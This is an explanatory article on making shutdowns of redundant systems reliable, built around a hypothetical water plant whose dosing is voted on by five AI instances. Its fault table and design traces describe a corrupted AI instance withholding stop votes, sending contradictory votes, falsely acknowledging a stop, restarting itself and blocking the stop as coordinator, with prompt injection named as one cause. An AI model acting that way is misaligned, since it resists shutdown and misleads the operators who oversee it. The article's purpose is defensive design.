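# Shutting down a redundant system when one member is faulty or corrupted

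## Redundant systems, votes and the two ways a shutdown can fail

A redundant system contains several copies of the same component so that it can keep working when one fails. The copies may be pressure sensors, valves, computers or, in some recent designs, AI agents. Redundancy guards against accidental stops, but it can make a deliberate stop harder because several copies affect whether the system runs, and some of them may be broken, compromised or unwilling when it has to stop. Industrial safety engineers and researchers in distributed computing (the study of programs that coordinate by messages across several machines) have both worked on this problem, but they use some of the same words for different things.

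### Why several copies, and why a vote

A service that runs on one computer is only as dependable as that computer. Where this is not good enough, Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* calls for several servers that fail independently, usually on separate processors that are physically and electrically isolated. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, similarly requires protection systems in nuclear plants to have enough redundancy and independence to withstand any single failure, and to be designed to fail into a safe state.

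When copies of a system disagree, the usual method is to go with the majority. In Schneider's account, this works if healthy copies that start alike and process the same requests in the same order produce the same output, so that an output that differs from the majority's points to a fault. AI models may not meet this condition. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, points out that engineers usually build randomness into large language models, and the same input does not always produce the same response. (Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment.) Two healthy copies of a model may therefore describe the same reading differently. Asking them only whether to stop or carry on makes their answers comparable, though they may still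 disagree on a borderline reading without either being faulty.

Engineers describe such votes with notation like "2oo3", short for "two out of three". The first number is how many votes a shutdown needs, and the second is how many devices have a vote, as Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* explains (an SIS, or safety instrumented system, is the equipment that shuts a plant down when a limit is passed). More generally, a *k-of-n stop rule* stops the system when at least k of its n members vote to stop. A *member* is any device or running program that has a vote on stopping.

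### A water plant with five AI instances

In this example, five AI instances, A to E, jointly control the chemical dosing at a drinking-water plant. An *instance* is one running copy of a program or AI model. Each instance reads the plant's sensors, and together they set how far the dosing valve opens. Closing the valve is the safe state. This assumes the plant can hold back under-treated water until its operators find the problem; a plant that can't would need a different safe state. At first, all five instances can vote on stopping, so n is 5.

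Parts of this already exist. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the vendor's own account, describes an AI agent at the Drayton Valley drinking-water plant that adjusts the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, within limits that the operators manage. The trade press counts chemical dosing among the most effective targets for this kind of control (WaterWorld, *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*). XMPro's *See It Work* advertises a team of four agents for the same job.

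The vote among five AI instances is a teaching device, not a recommended design. CISA says that predictive machine-learning models are typical in the layers near the machinery, and language models in the business layers above. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, head of the security firm Darktrace Federal, interprets the guidance as a call for caution about safety decisions that rely first on a language model.

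### Failure on demand and needless stops

Suppose that a wrong setting sends far too much chemical into the water. If the valve stays open, that is a *failure on demand*, meaning the system does not stop when it should. If the valve closes when the water is fine, that is a *needless stop*, which engineers call a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, sort the failures of shutdown systems into these two types. Their slides include a sensor that mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire, which would cause a needless stop.

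A needless stop normally leaves the plant in its safe state, but it still costs money and reduces safety. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) observes that frequent needless stops undermine operators' trust, and that operators may then bypass the shutdown function. Each restart is also a chance for human error. A needless stop is obvious when it happens, whereas the fault behind a failure on demand can stay hidden for months, because a jammed valve that is supposed to be open looks the same as a healthy one until it has to close.

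Requiring more votes for a shutdown makes false shutdowns less likely but missed ones more likely. With three members and a 1-of-3 rule, any member can stop the plant even if the other two withhold their votes, but one member with a bad sensor can also shut it down unnecessarily. Under a 3-of-3 rule, false alarms from two members have no effect, but one member that withholds its vote keeps the plant running through a real emergency. The 2-of-3 rule tolerates one faulty member whether it raises a false alarm or misses a real emergency, which partly explains why the rule is popular in industry.

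| Stop rule | Members that can refuse without preventing a stop | Members that can vote falsely without causing a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 0 | 2 |

Requiring one more vote lowers the middle column by one and raises the last column by one, so with three members no choice of rule improves both. Improving both requires more members, and their faults must be independent.

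The unanimity rule in the bottom row is the most worrying because it gives every member a *veto*, the power to prevent a stop by refusing or staying silent. At the water plant, a 5-of-5 rule means that A, B, C and D can all vote to close the valve while E's missing vote keeps it open. Kenexis describes a hardware equivalent, the 2oo2 arrangement, in which two switches are wired in parallel in a circuit that keeps the plant running. The plant stops only when both switches open, so if the contacts of one weld together, current continues to flow even when the other opens. In Kenexis's example, the pair fails to stop the plant on demand twice as often as a single switch would. Engineers still use this arrangement where the safety requirement is low and needless stops are expensive.

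Designers can give each instance a veto over shutdown without intending to. Suppose the five instances may change the valve setting only when all of them agree. This seems like ordinary caution for raising the dose, but closing the valve also changes the setting. Without a separate rule for closing it, any one instance can block the emergency stop.

### Silent members and lying members

Schneider calls a component faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification, whatever the reason. If the specification requires an instance to vote for a stop above a certain chemical concentration, an instance that reasons its way to the opposite conclusion is faulty, just as one with corrupted memory is. If the specification leaves the decision to the instance's judgement, a fault is much harder to establish, a difficulty that hardly arises with a pressure switch.

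The mildest kind is the *crash fault*, in which a member stops and sends nothing more. Schneider uses a version that is slightly easier to handle, "fail-stop", in which the failing component first enters a state that lets the others detect the failure. Real crashes may not be detectable in this way, and over a network a crashed member can look like a slow one.

At the other extreme is the *Byzantine fault*, in which a member behaves arbitrarily and may lie or tell different members different things. The name comes from a thought experiment in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who may send one colleague an order to attack and another an order to retreat. A Byzantine fault need not be malicious. In his lecture on the subject, Canini gives a software bug, a hardware failure and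 an attack as possible causes. AI instances have additional causes, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that a model reads. CISA lists prompt injection as a risk specific to AI systems. The letter f stands for the number of faulty members that a design must withstand.

Conflicting messages can cause harm when each member counts the votes itself. Suppose the water plant stops when three of its five members vote to stop. A and B vote to stop, while C and D see no reason to. E tells A and B that it votes to stop, but tells C and D that it votes to carry on. A and B count three votes to stop and consider the plant stopped, while C and D count two and keep dosing, although all four have correctly counted the votes they received. A single device that collected every vote would prevent this problem, but the stop would then depend on that device.

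A *quorum* is the number of members whose votes suffice for a decision, so a 3-of-5 stop rule has a quorum of three for stopping. Whether the votes reach a quorum depends partly on how the rule counts members that have sent nothing. Lamport and colleagues specify that a lieutenant who receives no order acts as if the order were to retreat. The designer of a shutdown likewise has to decide in advance whether a missing vote counts towards stopping or towards carrying on.

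### Two meanings of "safety"

Researchers in distributed computing judge a protocol, the rules by which the members exchange messages and decide, by two kinds of property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a *safety* property as one under which some bad thing does not happen, and a *liveness* property as one under which some good thing eventually does. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, uses traffic lights as an example. Lights that were green in both directions at once would violate safety, and a light stuck on red forever would violate liveness.

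For a vote, the bad thing is a wrong or contradictory decision, and the good thing is a decision of any kind. *Consensus in Distributed Systems*, a textbook chapter from James Madison University, sets three requirements for members that must agree on a value. All correct members must decide on the same value, they must decide on the value they proposed if they all proposed the same one, and each of them must eventually decide. Only the last is a liveness requirement. The other two are safety requirements in the computing sense, and a system that never decides anything satisfies both.

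Engineers use "safety" to mean physical safety. In its guidance, CISA uses the term only for this kind, called functional safety. Its examples of systems that can harm people or property include those that deliver chemical agents or control wastewater treatment.

A protocol can be safe in the computer scientist's sense and still be dangerous. Suppose the water plant has a 5-of-5 rule and E crashes. The other four instances detect the overdose and vote to stop, but the valve stays open while they wait for E's vote, for as long as E is silent. A computer scientist can truthfully call this protocol safe, because no two instances have reached different decisions and none has made a wrong one. Alpern and Schneider remark that a safety property can never require that something happen at some time, so it cannot require that an emergency stop happen.

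The two senses of "safety" also conflict when the valve closes on fewer votes than the rule requires. The protocol has violated its safety property, but IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, classes a fault that needlessly puts the equipment into its safe state as a "safe failure". One specialist could therefore report the closed valve as a safety violation and another as a safe failure. A shutdown specification would be clearer if it followed CISA's convention, kept "safety" for the physical sense, and used the full term "safety property" for the protocol.

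Liveness is too weak a requirement for a plant, because it only requires the valve to close eventually, and a valve that closes next week satisfies it. A useful requirement sets a deadline. This makes it a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because the system violates it at an identifiable moment, when time runs out and the valve is still open. They also prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For a stop rule, the safety part is that the valve must not close on fewer than k votes, and the liveness part is that it must close once k members have voted.

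### Deciding to stop and actually stopping

Even a prompt and correct vote only produces a decision, which other equipment must carry out. Ye's worked example of a shutdown function has three stages. Three pressure transmitters vote by a 2-of-3 rule on whether the pressure has reached 48 bar. A logic solver, the computer that processes their signals, gives the order to shut down. Two shutdown valves sit one behind the other in the pipe, and closing either one stops the flow. In an emergency the function works only if every stage does, so it fails if the logic solver is dead or both valves have jammed, even when all three transmitters work.

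Each stage has its own number of devices and its own rule, and each involves a trade-off between the two errors. For example, putting two valves in series makes it more likely that at least one closes when it must, but also that one closes by mistake.

At the water plant, the five votes correspond to the transmitters. Some component must still act on those votes to close the valve, and the choice of component can undo the voting rule. If the closing command has to pass through instance E, then E can block the stop without voting, even under a 1-of-5 rule. The valve must also stay closed, and an instance that lost the vote but still has access to the valve controls can reopen it a minute later. Closing the valve puts the plant in its safe state, but keeping it there may also require shutting down an instance.

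## How one member can block a shutdown

A shutdown must complete six stages. The members detect the danger and vote on it, and something collects their votes. A device then acts on the result, someone confirms that the plant has stopped, and the plant has to stay stopped. One faulty or corrupted member can make any stage fail if the design gives it a role there, even if nobody intended it to have that role.

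### A fault table for the water plant

In the table, a *broken* member fails by accident, for example through a crash, a frozen sensor or a bug. A *corrupted* member works against the shutdown because of an attacker, an injected prompt or its own reasoning. Some designs have a *coordinator*, a member that calls the vote and announces the result.

| Stage | A broken member | A corrupted member | Effect on the stop | What the operator sees |
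|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing: false report of health | reads a frozen sensor and reports that all is well | detects the overdose and reports that all is well | One stop vote fewer, and no spare takes over | A healthy status, perhaps with one reading that differs from the rest |
| Voting: silence | has crashed or is too slow | withholds its vote | One stop vote fewer; no stop if the rule needs every vote | A missing vote, which could also mean a slow network |
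| Voting: "no" | votes on a wrong reading | votes against the evidence | Same as silence | A prompt vote, possibly with plausible reasons |
| Collecting: nothing from the coordinator | crashes before it calls the vote or announces the result | never calls the vote, or keeps the result to itself | No stop, however many members want one | A quiet plant, or votes without an outcome |
| Collecting: different messages | has a bug that garbles some of its messages | tells some members "stop" and others "carry on" | Members reach different counts, and some may stop alone | Logs that contradict each other |
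| Acting | receives the order, but its output is stuck | receives the order and ignores it | A decision without a stop | "Stop decided", while chemical still flows |
| Confirming: acknowledgement without a stop | replies automatically, then fails to act | replies "stopped" and carries on | People stand down too early | "Stopped" on the screen, next to a flow meter that still shows flow |
| Staying stopped | restarts after a fault and resumes its old task | restarts itself or other members | Dosing resumes | A closed valve that opens again, or an instance with a recent start time |

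Where the rule counts only votes to stop, a member that stays silent has the same effect as one that votes "no". Silence at least leads operators to suspect a fault, but an AI instance may vote "no" on time and give sensible-sounding reasons, which an operator could mistake for a second opinion.

A faulty member that falsely reports it is healthy can disrupt a shutdown before the vote begins. Suppose the plant keeps a spare instance that takes over the vote of any member that fails. As long as E reports that it is healthy, the spare stays idle and E keeps its vote. E may also answer C and D while A and B hear nothing from it. According to James Madison University's chapter, healthy members with such conflicting observations cannot work out which to trust. The instances could then disagree about which of them are entitled to vote.

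Contradictory messages also make the faulty or corrupted member hard to identify. In the chapter's example with three generals, a loyal lieutenant whose colleague reports a different order cannot tell whether the colleague or the commander is lying. With four generals and a traitorous commander, the three loyal lieutenants can still agree on the majority order, but two of them cannot tell who the traitor is. Operators may face the same problem after a successful stop, when the valve is closed but the messages don't show which instance needs repair.

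An acknowledgement is only another message, so a flow meter behind the valve is better evidence of a shutdown than five messages that read "stopped". *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* (Skeen and Stonebraker, 1983) omits the final acknowledgements from the database protocol it studies because they help with bookkeeping and add nothing to fault tolerance. Requiring acknowledgements can also restore one member's veto after the voting rule has removed it. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes a coordinator that cannot finish its work because it is waiting for confirmation from a crashed member. Similarly, if the plant's procedure closes the valve only after all five instances have confirmed that they are ready, one silent instance keeps it open, even under a 3-of-5 rule.

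The restart problem is easy to overlook because restarting failed software is normally good practice. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes that several AI modules vote on each decision, and that a supervisor flag or automatically reboot any module that deviates too often from the others. A module that rejoins after a crash gets the current state of the task from its peers. The paper is a design proposal without experiments, and it does not discuss what these features would do during a shutdown. A supervisor that cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash would restart the instances that the operators had just stopped. If a restarted instance got its state from E, that state could show dosing in progress, and the instance could resume it. The supervisor would also reboot a correct instance if it kept detecting overdoses that the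 other four missed.

### Two-phase commit

Database researchers ran into the coordinator problem decades ago. A *transaction* is a set of changes that must take effect at every site or at none, such as a transfer between bank accounts stored on different computers. The classic way to ensure this is *two-phase commit*, which Skeen's *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (1981) traces to a report by Lampson and Sturgis and to Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978).

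In the first phase, the coordinator sends the transaction to all the sites, and each site votes yes or no. In the second, the coordinator collects the votes. If all the votes are yes, it tells the sites to *commit*, which makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it tells them to *abort*, and each site undoes whatever it had started.

Any site may refuse to commit, and Skeen and Stonebraker list some ordinary reasons, such as a network failure or a user who cancels. A missing vote has the same result. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004), Gray and Lamport explain that a coordinator aborts the transaction if it does not hear from a site soon enough. Aborting is a sensible default for a database because it leaves the data unchanged and the user can try again.

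Aborting unless every instance agrees is a bad default when the transaction is "close the valve", because any one instance can veto the closure and dosing then continues. A designer could choose this rule with good intentions. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that a system might require unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones, and they describe waiting for a quorum as the conservative choice, since the system does not act until it is reasonably sure. That holds when acting is the dangerous option. In an emergency stop the danger is failing to act, so a designer who classifies the stop as a sensitive action and requires unanimity makes the system less safe.

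Two-phase commit has another weakness, which appears even when every site votes yes. Before it votes, a site can abort on its own. Once it has voted yes, as Skeen and Stonebraker explain, it can abort only together with the others, so it depends on the coordinator to tell it the result of the vote.

Skeen describes a case with three sites, the first of which is the coordinator. The third site votes yes, but the other two crash before it receives the result. It cannot safely abort, because the second site may have received an order to commit and carried it out. It cannot safely commit either, because one of the crashed sites may have voted no. It can only wait until one of them recovers. Protocols that can force a working site to wait like this are called *blocking*. In Gray and Lamport's version, a single crash is enough to cause this, because if the coordinator fails after every site has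 voted yes, the others cannot tell what it decided.

While a site waits, it keeps its data locked, so other users cannot access it. Skeen and Stonebraker point out that the weakest component can therefore limit the availability of data on perfectly reliable machines. *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery* adds that the wait lasts until the coordinator recovers, which may take a long time. At the water plant, A to D would all have voted to close the valve, but the chemical would keep flowing while they waited to hear from E. A repair would end the wait if E had crashed, but a corrupted E may be running normally, with no recovery to wait for.

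Skeen's remedy is a third phase. Once every site has voted yes, the coordinator tells them all to prepare to commit, and it gives the order to commit only after they have replied. A site that has not received the "prepare" message knows that nobody has committed, and a site that has received it knows that everybody voted yes. If the coordinator crashes, the remaining sites choose a backup, which can decide from its own state. If the backup has received the "prepare" message, it has the others prepare too and then orders them to commit. If it has not, it orders them to abort. Skeen assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which sites have crashed, and both assumptions are hard to meet in a real network.

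Gray and Lamport solve the problem by replacing the single coordinator with several. With 2F + 1 coordinators, their protocol keeps working as long as F + 1 of them are working, so a system with five coordinators can survive two crashes. *The Computer System Trail* often favors keeping two-phase commit and turning each participant into a group of copies that is unlikely to fail as a whole.

All these remedies deal with crashes but leave each member's veto in place. In Skeen's three-phase protocol and in Gray and Lamport's, the transaction still commits only if every participant is willing. Gray and Lamport also state that a failed process in their model stops and never acts wrongly, which excludes corrupted members. A shutdown built on two-phase commit therefore has two defects, the unanimous vote and the single coordinator, and fixing one does not fix the other.

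### One corrupted member in three designs

The following traces show the two defects separately. In each, a wrong setting causes an overdose. Instances A to D are healthy and all detect the overdose, while E is corrupted. A simple controller at the valve, separate from the five instances, closes the valve when it receives what the rule requires.

| Step | 5-of-5 | 3-of-5, with E as fixed coordinator | 3-of-5, no coordinator |
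|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the vote | Any instance can vote at any time | Only E can call a vote, and it does so | Any instance can vote at any time |
| Voting | A to D send stop votes to the valve controller; E sends "carry on" or nothing | A to D send stop votes to E | A to D send stop votes to the valve controller; E sends "carry on" or nothing |
| Counting | The controller has four votes and needs five | E has four votes, one more than the rule needs | The controller has the three votes it needs, and a fourth |
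| Acting | The controller keeps waiting | E sends the controller nothing | The controller closes the valve |
| Result | **No stop** | **No stop** | **Stop** |

Under a 5-of-5 rule, all five instances must agree before the valve closes. E's veto alone can therefore keep it open, even though the valve controller, the network and the other four instances are working correctly.

The middle design has a reasonable voting rule, and four instances voted for the stop, but none of them can send that result to the controller. If A had been the coordinator, the valve would have closed despite E. If each instance is equally likely to be the corrupted one, this design fails in one case in five, and failure is more likely if an attacker can choose which instance to corrupt.

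The obvious fix is to replace a coordinator that does not do its job. deVadoss and Artzt describe a leader whose proposals the other modules validate. If they do not accept its output, or do not reach agreement by a deadline, they choose a new leader. But this only works if the members know that a vote is due. If E never calls the vote, no result is overdue and the plant seems to be running normally. The clock therefore has to start when any instance detects the danger, whether or not the coordinator has called a vote. The shutdown can also fail at the deadline. In the protocol that James Madison University's chapter describes, the leader abandons a request when the other members respond too slowly, so a stop request would be dropped and the valve would stay open.

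Replacing the coordinator can also leave two members claiming the job. Gray and Lamport observe that a classic database textbook doesn't explain what a process should do when it hears from both, and that preventing this situation is as hard as the original commit problem.

The design without a coordinator can still stop the system because the instances' votes reach the valve controller without passing through another instance. Gray and Lamport use a similar shortcut to save time in the last step of their protocol, where the voting processes can send their votes directly to everyone who needs the result. In a shutdown, this also removes a place where one member could hold up the outcome. The valve controller is still a single device whose failure would prevent the stop, but this is true of all three designs, and the controller is much simpler than an AI instance.

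The stop still depends on how many healthy instances notice the overdose. Since E doesn't vote for the stop, three of the other four must. If only A and B detect the overdose, E's missing vote keeps the valve open. Lost messages have the same effect as missing votes, so the design also needs a way to make sure votes are delivered.

### Blocked stops and partial stops

A stop can be *blocked*, meaning that no member stops, or *partial*, meaning that some members stop while others carry on. E's contradictory votes in the earlier example led to a partial stop, but one can also happen when no member lies. Skeen points out that sending several messages is not a single event, so a site can crash after sending only some of them. Suppose the coordinator sends the shutdown order to one instance at a time and crashes after reaching A and B. C, D and E never receive the order and continue to control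 the valve.

A partial stop is often better than none. If five agents each do harm independently, stopping two removes part of the harm. If two shutdown valves are in series, closing one stops the flow as well as closing both.

A partial shutdown is worse than a blocked one when the members keep one another in check. Once A and B shut down, only three instances can vote and the rule still requires three votes, so E can veto a stop, which the 3-of-5 rule was meant to prevent. E also gains influence over the dose if a majority of the running instances sets it, because E now needs to mislead only one other instance instead of two. A designer can protect the stop rule by having the valve controller keep A's and B's stop votes on record after they shut down, but this doesn't reduce E's influence over the dose.

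Stopping part of the equipment can also be dangerous when one part offsets another. Suppose the plant adds an acidic coagulant through one valve and an alkali through a second valve to keep the water from becoming too acidic. If the alkali valve closes and the coagulant valve stays open, the water may be worse than if both had stayed open. The two valves need to close together, or at least the coagulant valve needs to close first.

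A partial stop can also mislead the operators. When two instances correctly report that they have shut down, the operators may believe that the rest are following. In a blocked stop, the screen shows that nothing has happened, so someone is likely to use the manual valve.

Skeen treats commit and abort as equally irreversible. If one database site commits and another aborts, the data stay inconsistent, so it is better for a site to wait than to risk a mixed outcome. At the plant, only the choice to carry on is hard to reverse. An instance that carries on can still stop a minute later, but the chemical it has added in the meantime is already in the water. If a partial stop is harmless at a given plant, an instance that has lost contact with the coordinator can therefore stop without knowing what the others have done, which Skeen's third site cannot safely do. The worst that can follow is a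 needless stop.

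## Choosing whether members agree to stop or agree to keep running

The members of a redundant system can vote on whether to stop or on whether to keep running. Under a *stop-vote rule*, the dosing valve at the water plant stays open until enough instances vote to close it. Under a *run-permission rule*, it stays open only while enough instances approve of dosing. With matching thresholds, the two rules give the same result as long as the valve controller receives a response from every instance, but the results can differ when some instances fail to respond.

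### How each rule treats silence

Suppose a system stops when k of its n members vote to stop. If every member either votes to stop or approves running, k stop votes leave at most n − k approvals, so "stop at k votes" is the same rule as "run only while at least n − k + 1 members approve". With five instances and k = 3, the valve closes at three stop votes and stays open only while at least three instances approve. With k = 2, it stays open only while at least four approve.

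Let s be the number of stop votes, r the number of approvals and q the number of silent members, so that s + r + q = n. The stop-vote rule stops the system when s ≥ k. The run-permission rule stops it when r ≤ n − k, which is the same as s + q ≥ k, so it counts every silent member as a vote to stop.

| Stop votes | Approvals | Silent | Rule: three stop votes close the valve | Rule: three approvals keep it open |
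|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Closes | Closes |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Stays open | Stays open |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Stays open | Stays open |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Stays open | **Closes** |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Stays open | **Closes** |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Stays open | **Closes** |

A single silent instance changes the outcome only if the other four are evenly split. The case in the bottom row is more worrying because if someone cuts the cable between the instances and the valve controller, no votes can reach the controller. Under the stop-vote rule, dosing then continues even if all five instances vote to stop.

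Run permission therefore protects well against crashes and broken networks. It protects less well against a corrupted member, which can still send approvals. If E is trying to keep dosing going, its approval has the same effect as a "no" under the stop-vote rule. Run permission does make it harder for an outside attacker to keep the valve open, because blocking messages is no longer enough. The attacker has to produce three approvals, by corrupting instances or forging their messages. However, anyone who can block messages can stop the plant, and members can also stop it by withholding approval without good reason.

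### Circuits that trip when the power fails

Process plants usually build this default into the wiring. Kenexis explains that they generally prefer equipment that "de-energises to trip". Power or air pressure holds a valve in its normal position, and a spring moves it to its safe position when that supply is lost. At the water plant, air pressure would hold the dosing valve open against a spring, so either a deliberate stop or a burst air line would close it.

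Kenexis's 1-of-2 arrangement has two switches in series in a circuit that keeps the plant running. Current flows only while both are closed, so each closed switch acts as an approval to keep running, and a loose wire has the same effect as a vote to stop. A switch with welded contacts acts as a false approval, but the other switch can still break the circuit. The textbook chapter *safety instrumented functions and systems* counts two valves in a pipeline the same way, as 1-of-2 for stopping the flow and 2-of-2 for allowing it.

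Cutting the power cannot move a jammed valve, and the system will not cut the power if a sensor is stuck at a normal reading. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), an engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers the loss of power, air supply and control signal, but excludes failures inside the instruments.

Software needs an explicit default for missing inputs. According to Rockwell Automation's *De-Energize to Trip systems*, the company's safety controller sets all its outputs to 0 when it detects a fault, and reads the inputs from a faulty module as 0. This is only safe where 0 means "stop". For certain paired inputs, the safe value on one channel is 1, so programmers following the manual add logic to supply it. A similar mistake would be easy to make at the water plant. If the controller stores a stop vote as 1 and a vote to carry on as 0, and fills gaps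 with 0, it will count every crashed instance as a vote to carry on.

### Railway computers that must agree

Some railway systems require computers to agree before a vehicle can proceed. Shook (1986), in *Microprocessors in Fail-Safe Systems*, describes a small automated passenger system that his company, GRS, helped build for a 1972 transport exhibition near Washington. Two minicomputers ran the same program, and a comparator let the vehicles proceed only if both produced identical results. The system carried more than 10,000 people in two months. Microchip's *System Design Approach* calls the general principle "composite fail-safety". Under this principle, a system carries out a non-restrictive decision, such as letting a train proceed, only if several independent items agree, but it can carry out a restrictive decision, such as holding the train, without that agreement.

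Comparing the outputs of two computers can reveal a fault, but not which computer is wrong. In their description of the railway computers made by Thales, Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer say that a 2-of-2 arrangement therefore detects a failure without tolerating it. With three computers and a 2-of-3 vote, the majority can outvote the faulty one and the service continues. They rate the two arrangements as equally safe, but the 2-of-2 arrangement as less available.

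Thales uses "2oo2" in the opposite sense from the process industry. Its two computers must agree before the train may proceed, so either one can stop it, whereas Kenexis's 2oo2 needs two votes to stop. In Kenexis's notation, the Thales system would be 1oo2 for stopping. An engineer who copies the label from one industry to the other could build a system in which either member can block a stop. The difference doesn't matter in the 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 cases. If k of n members must agree to keep running, n − k + 1 can force a stop, and in these cases that number equals k. A specification should state whether the votes are to stop or to keep running.

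### Watchdogs and fresh approvals

An approval is only useful if it is current. If an instance sends "approve" and then crashes, a controller that keeps the last message it received will go on counting that approval indefinitely.

The usual remedy is a *watchdog timer*, which forces a reset or a safe state unless the program it supervises restarts it in time. A hung program cannot restart the timer, so the timer runs out and triggers the stop. But a plain watchdog only shows that some part of the program is still running. An AI instance might have a background routine that restarts the timer every second even though the model itself has stopped reading the sensors.

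Shook describes a stricter version in GRS's later railway computers. The processor tests itself in every cycle, and each group of tests produces a "checkword" if it passes. A separate device, the "vital driver", permits an output only while complete sets of correct checkwords keep arriving. The processor never stores correct checkwords permanently, so it must rerun the tests to get them. At the water plant, an instance could have to include the latest sensor reading and its time in every approval. This would catch a stuck instance but not a corrupted one, which can read the sensor and approve anyway.

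The output signal can also get stuck. *Railway control signal dynamic output interlocking systems* (Norton and Brown, 1981) describes a patented design in which three computers send a steady signal for the safe setting and an alternating one for the potentially unsafe setting. An output that freezes becomes steady, which is the signal for the safe setting.

### Leases and how long they let a system run on

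Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a *lease* as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited period. They developed it for computers that keep local copies of files from a server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server may not change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer becomes unreachable, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change. Their example uses a term of 10 seconds.

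A lease is useful for a shutdown because it ends without a message. At the water plant, each instance could send the valve controller an approval that lasts 10 seconds and renew it every few seconds. The controller would close the valve once fewer than three approvals were valid. Each approval is a *run permission*, an authorisation to keep operating that lapses unless renewed.

How long can dosing continue after the last renewal that counts? Three quantities matter:

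- T is the term of the approval.
- d is the longest time an approval can take to reach the controller.
- ρ is the largest fraction by which the controller's clock may run slow.

If the controller starts counting when the approval arrives, the longest run-on after the instance sent it is

d + T / (1 − ρ).

If the term is 10 seconds, the delay is at most 0.5 seconds and the controller's clock may run 1% slow, the controller takes up to 10 / 0.99 = 10.1 seconds to count to ten, and dosing can continue for up to 10.6 seconds. The 1% figure is a generous allowance for an electronic clock. If A, B and C stop approving while D and E carry on, the 10.6 seconds start from the last approval sent by A, B or C.

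Gray and Cheriton allow for these errors by subtracting from the holder's term the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance ε for clock uncertainty. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and an ε of 0.1 seconds, the controller would count only 9.4 seconds. Even on the slow clock, that count takes less than 9.5 seconds, so dosing ends just within 10 seconds of the last approval.

Both results depend on the limit on network delay. Without it, an approval that spent a minute in a congested network would still count as new when it arrived. To avoid this, the controller can put a new number in each request for approval, require the instance to repeat that number in its answer, and start counting when it sends the request. The instance can answer only after the request is sent, so the run-on after its answer is at most 10.1 seconds, however slow the network is.

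Whether 10 seconds is short enough depends on the plant. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining magazine, uses the relation

process safety time = time to trip + available response time,

where process safety time is how long the plant has between a failure and the resulting harm. Suppose an overdose becomes harmful after 60 seconds and three instances need 20 seconds to detect it and stop approving. That leaves 40 seconds. With the 10-second lease and a valve that takes 5 seconds to close, the stop takes 15.6 seconds by the simple count. With a 60-second lease it would take 66.1 seconds, which is too long.

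A shorter lease reduces the run-on, but a few late messages can then close the valve needlessly. Accepting explicit stop votes as well can ease this conflict. A stop vote cancels the sender's approval at once, so the plant waits for the lease to expire only when the vote does not get through.

Gray and Cheriton identify two dangerous clock errors, a holder's clock that runs slow and a grantor's clock that runs fast. A slow clock in the valve controller, the holder here, prolongs dosing. If the grantor's clock runs fast, an operator could think dosing has ended and open a pipe too early. The opposite errors only end the permission sooner than necessary. The clocks can show different times as long as there is a known limit on how far they drift.

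Gray and Cheriton exclude certain Byzantine faults, including clock failures. A corrupted lease holder can ignore the expiry, so the timer belongs in the valve controller, not the instances. If the controller's clock stops, ρ reaches 1 and the run-on has no limit. A separate watchdog, or an alternating output like Norton and Brown's, can then close the valve.

### Why a stop needs less coordination than other decisions

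Most shared decisions need *coordination*, in which members wait for one another before they act. For example, if A orders the controller to set the dose to 5 and B orders it to set the dose to 3, the result depends on which order arrives last, so the members have to agree on a sequence.

Agreeing to stop is simpler if no member can withdraw its stop vote until the operators clear the emergency. The valve then closes once three members have voted to stop, whatever order their votes arrive in, and a duplicate or fourth vote has no effect.

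*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the theorem behind this. A program P is *monotonic* if additional input can add to its output but never remove anything from it, so if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T). By the CALM theorem ("Consistency As Logical Monotonicity"), a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the outcome does not depend on the timing or order of messages.

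Two tasks show when machines need to check with each other before acting. In the first, several machines look for a deadlock, a circle of transactions that each wait for the next. Once a machine has found such a circle, further information cannot undo it, so the machine can report it immediately. In the second, the machines look for data to delete because nothing refers to it any more. A machine that finds no reference may not have received information about one yet, so it must check with all the others before it deletes anything.

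Suppose the valve controller outputs "stop" once it has received stop votes from three different instances. This resembles the deadlock, because further stop votes can never cancel the stop. The conclusion "there will be no stop" resembles the deletion, because a late vote can overturn it. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) makes a similar point with an election among three voters. Announcing a winner who already has two votes needs no coordination, but closing the polls early irrevocably excludes ballots that could still arrive. The valve controller should therefore never close a vote as "failed" while the episode lasts.

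This gives designers another reason to separate the stop from the protocol that sets the dose. Unlike the dose, the stop doesn't need an agreed sequence of orders, so it doesn't have to wait for a coordinator.

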